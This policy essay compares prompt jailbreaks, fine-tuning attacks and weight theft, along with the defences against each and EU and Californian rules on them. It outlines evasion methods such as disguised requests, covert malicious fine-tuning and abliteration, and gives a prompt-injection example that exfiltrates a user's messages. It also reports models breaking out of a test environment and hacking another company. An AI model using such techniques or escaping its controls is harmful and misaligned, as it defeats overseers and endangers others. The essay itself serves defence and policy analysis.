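# Why policy texts blur jailbreaks, fine-tuning attacks and theft of model weights

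## Three ways around a model's safeguards

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use safeguards to try to stop the models from helping people do serious harm. People get around these safeguards in three main ways. They can word a request so that the model answers it anyway (a prompt jailbreak), train the model further until it stops refusing (a fine-tuning attack), or copy the model from the computers that hold it and run it themselves (weight theft). Laws, company policies and news reports often describe these routes in the same words or mention only some of them, even though the routes require different access, change different things and leave the developer with different remedies.

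### Weights, safeguards and who runs the model

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, its weights, arranged in layers. Text goes in, the first layer transforms it, the next layer transforms the result, and eventually an answer comes out. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes training as gradually adjusting those numbers, which often start out random, until the output is close to what the developer wants. The first round of training, on books and web pages, accounts for part of a total cost of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, a later round on a much smaller set of examples, fits the model to a task such as holding a conversation. Once a model exists, further fine-tuning is fairly cheap. So the weights hold most of what the developer paid for, in a form that anyone with suitable hardware can run.

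Rescorla also points out that, unless the developer prevents it, a current model will attempt whatever the user asks, including producing harmful material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides safeguards into those that developers build into the weights and those that they place around the running model. Trained refusals are in the weights, because fine-tuning has taught the model to decline certain requests. Filters are separate programs, often AI models themselves, that check the user's input and the model's output. Account checks and bans are kept in the company's customer records. The location matters because someone who takes the weights also gets the trained refusals, but not the filters or the customer records.

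Users reach a hosted model only through the servers of its developer or a cloud company, either in a chat window or through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. (Many people call such models open source, but the developers often keep the training code and data to themselves.)

Some developers of hosted models also sell fine-tuning as a service, which causes a lot of confusion. The developer uses the customer's examples to train a separate version of the model on its own servers, and the customer uses that version without holding its weights. Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model that customers could fine-tune through an API. Anyone other than the original developer who changes a model, whether through such a service or on a downloaded copy, is called a downstream modifier. Many downstream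 modifiers have ordinary purposes, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking.

A model can be both hosted and open-weight. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI began serving its Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. For those eleven days Moonshot could change the model for everyone who used it, but since then it has been able to do so only for people who use the model on its servers.

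### The routes compared

A prompt jailbreak is an input that gets an unaltered model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The attacker only needs to be able to send the model text, which for a hosted model usually means having an account. The attacker is therefore the user, and Rescorla describes user and provider as opponents, since the user wants output that the provider has designed the model to withhold. The jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so the next person who asks the question plainly still gets a refusal.

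A fine-tuning attack is further training that removes or weakens a model's safeguards. Developers use fine-tuning to build refusals into a model's weights, and more fine-tuning can remove them. The attacker needs either a fine-tuning service or a copy of the weights. *Guardrails Under Test* cites successful attacks of both kinds, against a hosted commercial model and against an open-weight one. People who hold a copy can also edit the weights directly, without training, which is called abliteration. This isn't strictly fine-tuning, but it also changes the weights and leaves the developer in the same position, so it makes sense to treat the two together. The word "attack" can mislead, because safeguards can also be weakened by accident. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes research in which well-meaning users did this while tuning a model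 for some other purpose.

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights from the systems where they are stored or run. Rescorla considers this a conventional cyberattack, with the same risk as for any confidential file on an internet-connected system. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case.

A partial case has come up since. In November 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other companies, disclosed more about two break-ins in October. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the intruders reached datasets and other AI-related data. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, adds that they gained unauthorised access to incomplete model weights belonging to some customers. This does not establish that anyone took a working model, and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks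 AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the intruders as a criminal group looking for access tokens to resell. Still, Fireworks AI held the weights, so its customers had to rely on its security.

A legal duty usually depends on what the attacker needed, what changed, who could see it, and who could have stopped it or can still fix it.

| | Prompt jailbreak | Fine-tuning attack | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The ability to send the model text | A fine-tuning service, or a copy of the weights | A way into the systems that store or run the weights |
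| What changes | Nothing in the model | The weights | Who holds the weights |
| Who can notice | The company that runs the model; possibly nobody if the user runs a private copy | The company that runs the fine-tuning service; possibly nobody if the training happens on a private copy | Whoever guards the systems, if the intrusion leaves traces |
| Can the developer undo it? | It can block a repeat on its own servers, but cannot take back the answer | It can delete a tuned version on its own servers, but not one elsewhere | No |
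| Who could have prevented it | The developer, through training and filters; a host, through filters | The company that runs the service; for an open-weight model, mainly the developer, before release | The developer, or the company that held the weights for it |

### One request and the morning after

Suppose a man asks a hosted model for working help with breaking into a hospital's computer network, and the model refuses.

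He rewords the request until he gets his answer. If something flagged the conversation, the developer finds it in its logs the next morning. The developer can then adjust a filter, add the case to the next round of training and ban the account. In *AI Safety Part I*, lecture slides for a Stanford course, Stamos (2026) contrasts this kind of central patch, which takes effect immediately, with copies already out in the world, which can't be patched. The patch doesn't help the hospital, because the man already has his answer. But the same wording should fail for the next person who tries it, though a different wording may still work.

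Suppose he pays for a fine-tuning job instead, and the tuned version answers the plain question. Everyone else's model is unchanged. The developer can close his account, delete the tuned version from its own disks and search other customers' training files for the same pattern. If the developer also runs its filters on tuned models, the man had to get past those too, because his training job changed only the weights.

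If he had tuned a downloaded open-weight model, the developer would have had no account to close and nothing to delete. Platforms such as Hugging Face, where many developers publish open-weight models, can take down versions that people post. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual users, but motivated users can keep a copy or find one elsewhere.

In the last version he belongs to a group that has broken into the developer's systems, copied the weights and set the model up on its own machines. The trained refusals came with the weights, so his first attempt may well fail. But no filter checks the text, the developer has no logs of it, and there is no account to ban. The group can keep trying prompts for as long as it likes, or fine-tune the refusals away. The developer can fix the security flaw, replace its passwords, call the police and add a new filter to its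 hosted service, but none of this affects the stolen copy. Rescorla observes of published weights that attack techniques improve, so a model that seemed safe on release may not stay safe. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights.

The group in this last case used two routes, first stealing the weights and then fine-tuning the model or using a jailbreak if it found one. Bengio and colleagues warn of this sequence, in which thieves remove the safeguards from the most capable models. The harmful answer then has two causes, a security failure at the company that held the weights and fine-tuning by outsiders, perhaps months later. Someone who reads only the answer would have trouble telling which route or routes led to it.

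### Four things that people confuse with the routes

Prompt injection is the most common source of confusion. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term, complained that people keep using it to mean jailbreaking, and Willison (2024) is a post about the distinction. By his definitions, which the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, injection is an attack on an application that combines its developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking is an attack on the safety filters built into the model. Rescorla distinguishes them by who the attacker is. In injection, as he uses the term, a third party has planted the text and the user is the victim. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, and text hidden in the email causes the assistant to send the user's other messages to a stranger. Banning the user's account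 is a sensible response to a jailbreak, but here it would punish the victim. Careful writers also mix the terms. For example, Bengio and colleagues support a sentence about attempts to bypass safeguards with a chart of prompt injection success rates.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers do it with their own models to get smaller and cheaper ones, but disputes arise when the student belongs to a competitor. In September 2026 three US agencies said that six China-based firms had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation copies the teacher's abilities but not its weights, and the firm that trains the student decides what further safeguards to add. It need not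 involve any harmful requests. Distillation leaves heavy traffic (over three million exchanges in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, by Rescorla's account), whereas theft may leave signs of a break-in. Rescorla nonetheless introduces distillation as remote extraction of a model's parameters, which encourages readers to classify it as theft.

A developer that deliberately releases a model's weights cannot recall them, just as it cannot after a theft, but nobody has broken in, and the licence may expressly permit changes. The developer can also prepare for a planned release by keeping dangerous material out of the training data or by giving outside auditors full access first, whereas a thief takes the model in whatever state it is in. The terminology is loose here too. CFG, writing about what people can do with published weights, uses "jailbreaking" for bypassing the built-in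 safeguards and mentions fine-tuning as the alternative, so a reader could easily conclude that a jailbreak requires downloading the model.

In some cases, the model itself evades its controls. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident that had occurred while it was evaluating a model. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI's AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, which was Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) concluded that models are becoming more capable of complex cyber operations, particularly once someone has removed the safeguards against such operations. The barrier that failed in this case was the one around the test. A rule against people who circumvent safeguards would be hard to apply here, because the AI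 systems themselves got past the barrier.

These distinctions matter when somebody has to comply with a rule, because a clause written for one route may not cover the others. A duty to keep filters up to date applies to jailbreaks but does nothing about a stolen copy of the model. Customers with an account can still use a clever prompt even if the developer meets a duty to secure the weights. Other clauses contain a reporting trigger, the condition that makes an event reportable. If the trigger is "unauthorised access", it might cover a break-in but miss a version that a paying customer fine-tuned with permission.

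## What stops each route, and how well

Developers put several defences around a hosted model because each one sometimes fails. They designed most of these defences to stop jailbreak prompts, and outsiders have spent thousands of hours testing them. There is much less evidence on how to protect a model that somebody has fine-tuned or stolen.

### Refusal training

Once trained into a model, refusals add almost nothing to the cost of running it, because the model generates a refusal like any other answer. But the developer can train on only a sample of requests, and has to hope that the model will treat unfamiliar wordings the same way.

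Refusal training alone did little against determined people in early 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Anthropic's Claude on a sample of prompts that outsiders had written to get weapons information out of it. A version with no safety training gave a detailed harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts, and one with refusal training to about 14%. Both figures are low, probably because many of the outsiders had changed what the question meant to get it past the safeguards. When a classifier also checked the prompts, the rate fell to 2%, and adding a second classifier to check the answers lowered it to 0.5%.

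Refusal training has improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI chose those tests itself, and a real attacker will look for requests like the 8.5% that the model didn't refuse.

A model can also lose its refusals without ordinary users noticing. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, including some with the biology classifiers switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one early version without classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. With the full safeguards on, the model refused every time, so users of the finished product would not have noticed the gap. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of these requests without the classifiers.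 Thieves who copied the early version would have had hardly any refusals to remove, at least for requests of this kind.

### Classifiers

Filters are often classifiers, AI models that score how likely a conversation is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the request or cuts off the answer. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, so the share of attacks stopped is hard to interpret without the share of harmless requests blocked.

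Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and block. A model writes examples of each kind, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and their results are easy to confuse.

About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak of the first version, meaning a single prompting strategy that works on nearly every harmful question in a field. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one. No tester got all ten test questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, this version refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so Anthropic could hardly have used it in a product.

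The second version covered chemical weapons and was tested only against automated attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the model cost 23.7% more to run. The impressive result against human testers therefore comes from a different system than the tolerable increases in refusals and running cost.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers later got round this design. Some scattered a request through harmless-looking material, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made no sense without the question. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which judges the question and answer together. This needed 50% more computation than the previous system, so the team added a simpler first check and sent only suspicious exchanges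 to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

| Version | High-risk holes that testers found | Compute, compared with previous generation | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
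| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability here means an attack that got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

The saving in compute is the firmest of these results. Testers found one hole in 198,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the previous generation's rate. That's encouraging, but the counts are small enough that luck could account for some of the drop. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues compare their false refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured the previous generation's rate at only 0.073%, so the new design itself probably accounts for little of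 the difference.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The drop varies a lot between attacks, so a developer can't rely on it as a defense.

An average of one refused query in 2,000 also hides who gets refused. Sharma and colleagues found the increase more noticeable among chemistry questions, and people who work on software security have had the same trouble more recently. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that it had deliberately set to block many requests it considered probably harmless. Amazon researchers nevertheless found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained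 classifier now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more innocent requests during routine coding. (The 99% is for one known technique and shouldn't be read as a figure for jailbreaks in general.)

Fable 5's biology classifier was also very broad at first. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules to include detailed exemptions for legitimate uses, and argued that waiting for a narrower classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

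### Monitoring and bans

The testing company Gray Swan publishes the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt. In the November 2026 results of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, that chance on chemical weapons is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try more than once, however. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.986ⁿ, which passes one half at 50 attempts. At 5.7%, it would pass one half at 12. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failure and some requests are harder than others. Still, repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed, so it matters a great deal whether anyone notices the first dozen failures.

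To do that, the company has to keep conversations, search them for patterns, and close the accounts responsible. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* concedes that this policy causes real problems with customers, but defends it as a way to investigate jailbreaks. Even after a ban, a user may return under another name.

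### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, pays particular attention to how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By the time of its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found one for every system it had tested, though some took much more effort than others. In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, AISI got biological misuse requests past the first in 10 minutes, using a publicly known method. The second took over 7 hours, and AISI had to develop a new method.

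In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

The times of 10 minutes, seven hours and six hours can't be read as a trend, because the systems and subjects differ. AISI found much less progress outside biological misuse. Results also vary by provider. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker from AISI put the time needed to jailbreak recent models at between 30 minutes and five hours. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests that broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. AISI found almost no correlation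 between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, and concluded that the developer's effort matters most.

Counts of expert hours leave out automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI testers using a custom program to send one system thousands of prompts until it answered. Developers also automate the search. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours, the equivalent of about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

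AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its specialists to develop such an attack, but a novice may not have to develop one. The 10-minute break used a method that somebody else had already published, and anyone can copy a published method until the developer blocks it.

### Fine-tuning through a paid service

A developer that sells fine-tuning sees everything the customer sends. It can scan the training file for harmful examples, test the tuned model with harmful questions before releasing it, and keep its classifiers running afterwards. These checks are worthwhile because fine-tuning is very cheap to abuse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2024) undermined a model's safety training through OpenAI's service with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20.

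A scan of the training file should catch ten openly harmful examples, but it works less well against an attacker who expects it. Halawi and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, built a training file in which each example looked harmless by itself. The resulting version of GPT-4 followed disguised harmful instructions 99% of the time. It would have passed an ordinary safety test because it still refused undisguised ones.

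Newer classifiers that read the question and answer together may do better against such disguises. Probes are a harder case because they read a model's internal activity, which fine-tuning changes. The developer would need to check that a probe still works on each tuned version. According to AISI, access through fine-tuning services may add weaknesses that are difficult to fix.

The checks also burden honest customers, who have to let the developer inspect their data. A security firm's legitimate examples may look a lot like an attacker's. A developer can avoid some of these problems by offering fine-tuning only to customers it has vetted, but that means turning others away.

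### Fine-tuning a downloaded copy

Trained refusals are the only safeguards left on a downloaded copy of a model. Gomes cites AISI's 2025 finding that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards in minutes. Once they are gone, misuse is limited mainly by what the model never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested how long that kind of protection lasts. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier decided which of those to remove. The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added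 after the main training. Those safeguards have tended to fail within a few dozen steps. The filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can keep working once someone else has the model. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information if the user supplies it in the prompt or connects the model to a search tool. The models were also small by current standards, and a larger one might infer more of what the filter removed. AISI, several of whose researchers worked on the study, still considers it unclear how targeted and effective filtering can be in practice. Filtering would probably be harder to apply to hacking than to biology, since a model that is good at programming has already learned much of what a hacker needs. The developer also has to filter the data before training, so it can't add this protection to a finished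 model without retraining it from scratch.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it studied how dangerous they could become if a skilled attacker fine-tuned them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did what such an attacker might do. For biology, they trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating threats and gave it a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on practice break-ins called capture-the-flag exercises.

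The tuned models still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. They don't measure any safeguard, because the researchers assumed an attacker would remove the refusals and tested what the model could do without them.

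A result like this goes out of date as open-weight models improve. AISI has since found that two newer models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Each new open-weight model therefore needs its own worst-case test. The gap also limits what good safeguards on a hosted model can achieve, since people may be able to download a comparable model within months. AISI thinks this delay is still worth having because it gives defenders time to prepare.

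### Weight theft and the RAND levels

The usual scale for weight security has five levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. It comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND. The report also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the systems and people that guard a model.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit of their operation |
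|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One skilled person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable of these organisations, pursuing a top priority | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

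Many of RAND's recommended measures reduce the number of places and people the weights can leak from. The developer keeps the weights on a few closely watched systems, gives fewer staff access and restricts what the remaining software connections can do. It can also cap how fast data leaves the network. Large models take up so much storage that, with a cap in place, someone might notice a theft before the transfer finishes. These measures get in the way of ordinary work, because researchers use the weights every day. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

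Developers have tended to describe their security measures or their own standards rather than claim a RAND level. When Anthropic applied its ASL-3 security standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described protection against most non-state attackers but excluded sophisticated insiders. That is close to RAND's third level, SL3, but doesn't quite match it because SL3 includes insider threats. In September 2026, OpenAI listed stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) among its precautions for GPT-6 Astra. Neither precaution is enough to establish a level, because a level is a judgement about which attackers would fail, and two companies might carry out the same measures very differently.

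Outsiders can't easily check how well a developer protects its weights. AISI can test a chatbot by sending it prompts, but it would need the developer's permission to attack the network that stores the weights. The developer's own security also doesn't extend to outside hosts such as Fireworks AI.

### Which defences carry over

Much of a model's protection can be outside its weights. Claude Fable 5, for example, has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to a small number of trusted partners. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would not get its classifiers, so they would have something much closer to Mythos 5.

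The last column of the grid below covers both the theft and what the thief can do afterwards. "Helps" means that a defence makes the attack harder, and none of the entries means that a defence makes it impossible.

| Defence | Prompt jailbreak on a hosted model | Fine-tuning through a paid service | Fine-tuning a downloaded copy | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Helps, but a new wording may get past it | Little effect, because tuning can remove it | Little effect, for the same reason | Doesn't prevent theft; the thief can remove it |
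| Input and output classifiers | Helps a lot in the subjects they cover | Helps if the developer runs them on tuned versions | No effect, because the user can leave them out | No effect on a stolen copy |
| Monitoring and bans | Helps by limiting repeated attempts | Helps, because the developer can close the account | No effect | No effect on a stolen copy |
| Screening of training files and testing of tuned versions | No effect | Helps, but careful disguise can defeat it | No effect | No effect |
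| Filtering of the original training data | Helps, unless the user supplies the missing knowledge | Helps, with the same exception | Helps, and lasts longest in tests | Doesn't prevent theft; limits what the copy can do |
| Security around the weights | No effect | No effect | No effect, because the weights are already public | Helps before the theft, does nothing after it |

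## Duties to make safeguards hold, and who owes them after fine-tuning

A developer can sign a code of practice to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on the most capable models commits signatories to safeguards that withstand attacks, and it lists fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks together as examples. A defence that works against one often does nothing against the other, so what a signatory has to do depends a lot on who can access the weights.

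### What signatories promise

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025; "EU Code" for short) applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes any model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. But the Act requires every provider of such a model to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not it has signed. The provider is usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

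Under Measure 5.1, signatories will implement "appropriate" safeguards, which the Code calls safety mitigations. These must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", and signatories must choose them "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy".

The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for reducing systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Under the glossary, "including", the word that introduces the robustness requirement, marks a minimum, so robustness isn't optional. But the glossary doesn't define "sufficiently robust". The closest thing to a standard is the overall purpose of the commitment, which is to keep systemic risks acceptable, and each signatory writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The "or" in the bracket also makes it unclear whether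 every signatory has to address both attacks. A signatory that ignored one of them without a reason would have a weak case, because signatories also agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk.

Measure 5.1 then gives examples of safeguards, including filtered training data, filters on inputs and outputs, trained refusals and gradual release. The list doesn't match them to attacks, so a newcomer could read all of it without learning that an input filter doesn't protect a downloaded copy of the model. One example is holding back the weights at first, so the release strategy is both something a signatory must take into account and a safeguard it can choose.

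Appendix 3.3 repeats the bracket in its requirements for testing. Signatories must test how well their safeguards work under the same kinds of pressure, and they must test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their decision to release depends on it. They must also consider whether anyone has "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" their safeguards, and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. These three verbs come closer to separating the routes than the bracket does, since a jailbreak circumvents a refusal and fine-tuning can deactivate it, but the drafters attached no separate duties to them.

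The amount of testing therefore depends on the developer's argument for release. A company that argues its model is safe because it refuses questions about weapons must test those refusals rigorously. If it argues instead that the model couldn't help much even without refusals, it can test them less but must prove much more about the model's abilities. For that proof, Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and it lists fine-tuning among the methods. A signatory may therefore fine-tune its model to see how easily the safeguards can be removed, or to see what the model can do without them.

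Weight theft isn't in the bracket, because the drafters dealt with it separately in Commitment 6, on security.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Before that, it relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, which it expects to continue, as CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports. Signatories still have a lot of room to argue about how much robustness is sufficient.

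### The same clause in three settings

Customers of a hosted model without a fine-tuning service can't change its weights, so they attack its safeguards through prompts. To comply, a signatory needs classifiers, monitoring and bans, along with testers who try hard to get past them. Compliance can't require that no jailbreak ever works, since no system in AISI's 2025 report met that standard. A signatory would do better to argue that a jailbreak takes a lot of skill and time, and that the company would notice and respond before much harm followed.

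An attacker would have to steal this model before fine-tuning it, so a signatory could reasonably rely on its security measures to prevent fine-tuning attacks. But Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for the failure of both safety and security measures, so the signatory also has reason to consider what thieves could do with the model.

If the developer then opens a fine-tuning service, both attacks are possible. The developer has to find out how customers' training affects the model's refusals and whether the classifiers still work on tuned versions. The glossary's definition of "model" can include versions fine-tuned for different purposes and versions with different safeguards, so robust safeguards on the standard version are not enough if the risk comes from the tuned ones. Adding the service after launch probably counts as a material change, so the developer may have to reassess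 the risks and update its report to the AI Office before doing so.

The clause is hardest to apply to an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals and leave out the filters. The phrase about release strategy can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, a developer that publishes weights needs safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Filtering the training data comes closest to this at present, and if that isn't enough, the developer must withhold the weights. On a lenient reading, the developer only has to do what is feasible for that kind of release, so weak safeguards are acceptable because nobody has strong ones.

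The strict reading fits the rest of the EU Code better. Signatories may proceed only if the risk is acceptable, and they must ensure that it stays acceptable. If it doesn't, Measure 4.2 lets them restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of these steps affects copies that people have already downloaded, so the developer of an open-weight model has to get the decision right before release.

A developer can still make a case for releasing open weights by trying to show, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, that its model would add little danger even after a skilled attacker had fine-tuned it. That argument hardly depends on the model's refusals, so Appendix 3.3 requires little testing of them.

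The release-strategy phrase fixes much of the problem with the pairing, because it lets a signatory work out which attack matters for its own model. But Measure 5.1 gives no figure for how much resistance is enough, so the developers of the system that AISI broke in 10 minutes and the one it broke in seven hours could both call their safeguards sufficiently robust.

There is a good case for leaving the figure out. Any number the drafters had picked in July 2025 would probably be obsolete by now, and companies might have designed their safeguards to pass that one test. But without a number, a lot depends on the report that each signatory sends to the AI Office, which describes its safeguards, how they satisfy Measure 5.1 and where they fall short. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If a developer tested its safeguards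 against jailbreaks but not against fine-tuning attacks, outsiders might never find out.

### An EU ban that separates prompting from modification

EU lawmakers set a clearer rule in July 2026, though on a different subject. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Mayer Brown. The ban covers systems intended for these purposes. It also covers other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

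According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adequate safeguards must take account of foreseeable ways to get round them without significant technical modification. When someone does get round them, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system. The recital gives open-source releases as an example of where the reasonable measures may differ.

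A provider therefore has to plan for people who reword their requests, and much less for people who retrain the model. How much less depends on the meaning of "significant", which the article doesn't define. Someone who spends 20 cents on ten training examples has made very little effort but may have changed the model's behaviour completely. The provider may have to guard against this if significance is measured by effort, but probably doesn't if it is measured by effect.

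Three months before lawmakers adopted the ban, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers with appropriate safeguards shouldn't be liable for jailbreaks or misuse by third parties, and was particularly concerned about open-source developers. The final text partly adopts this position. A single successful jailbreak doesn't put a careful provider in breach, but regulators consider foreseeable jailbreaks when judging whether the safeguards were adequate.

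The same line might not suit the EU Code, which was written partly out of concern about chemical and biological weapons. A group that wants such a weapon has a strong reason to put effort into modifying a model.

### California's duty to describe

*California SB 53* (2025) leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. It applies mainly to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, and comply with it. The subjects include "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks", reviewing before deployment whether the mitigations are adequate, and using third parties to assess how well they work.

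Neither jailbreaks nor fine-tuning attacks are on the list. Circumvention does come up, but only where a model gets round human oversight by itself.

A developer could write at length about jailbreaks, leave out its fine-tuning service and still have described its mitigations, and officials would struggle to say what was missing. But if it promised to test every fine-tuned version, it would have to do so. A cautious company therefore has a reason to promise less, because the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids materially false statements about compliance.

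The general wording won't need amending when a new kind of attack appears, and it avoids suggesting that one safeguard could deal with both routes. But an EU official can cite the bracketed text in Measure 5.1 when asking a signatory what it did about fine-tuning, while a Californian official has no equivalent text to cite.

SB 53 also doesn't cover most people who modify someone else's model. It counts the computing power used for both the original training and later fine-tuning when deciding whether a model is a frontier model. But on the natural reading, a person becomes a frontier developer only by using enough computing power to meet the threshold themselves, or intending to, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model with little computing power doesn't qualify.

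### When a modifier becomes a provider

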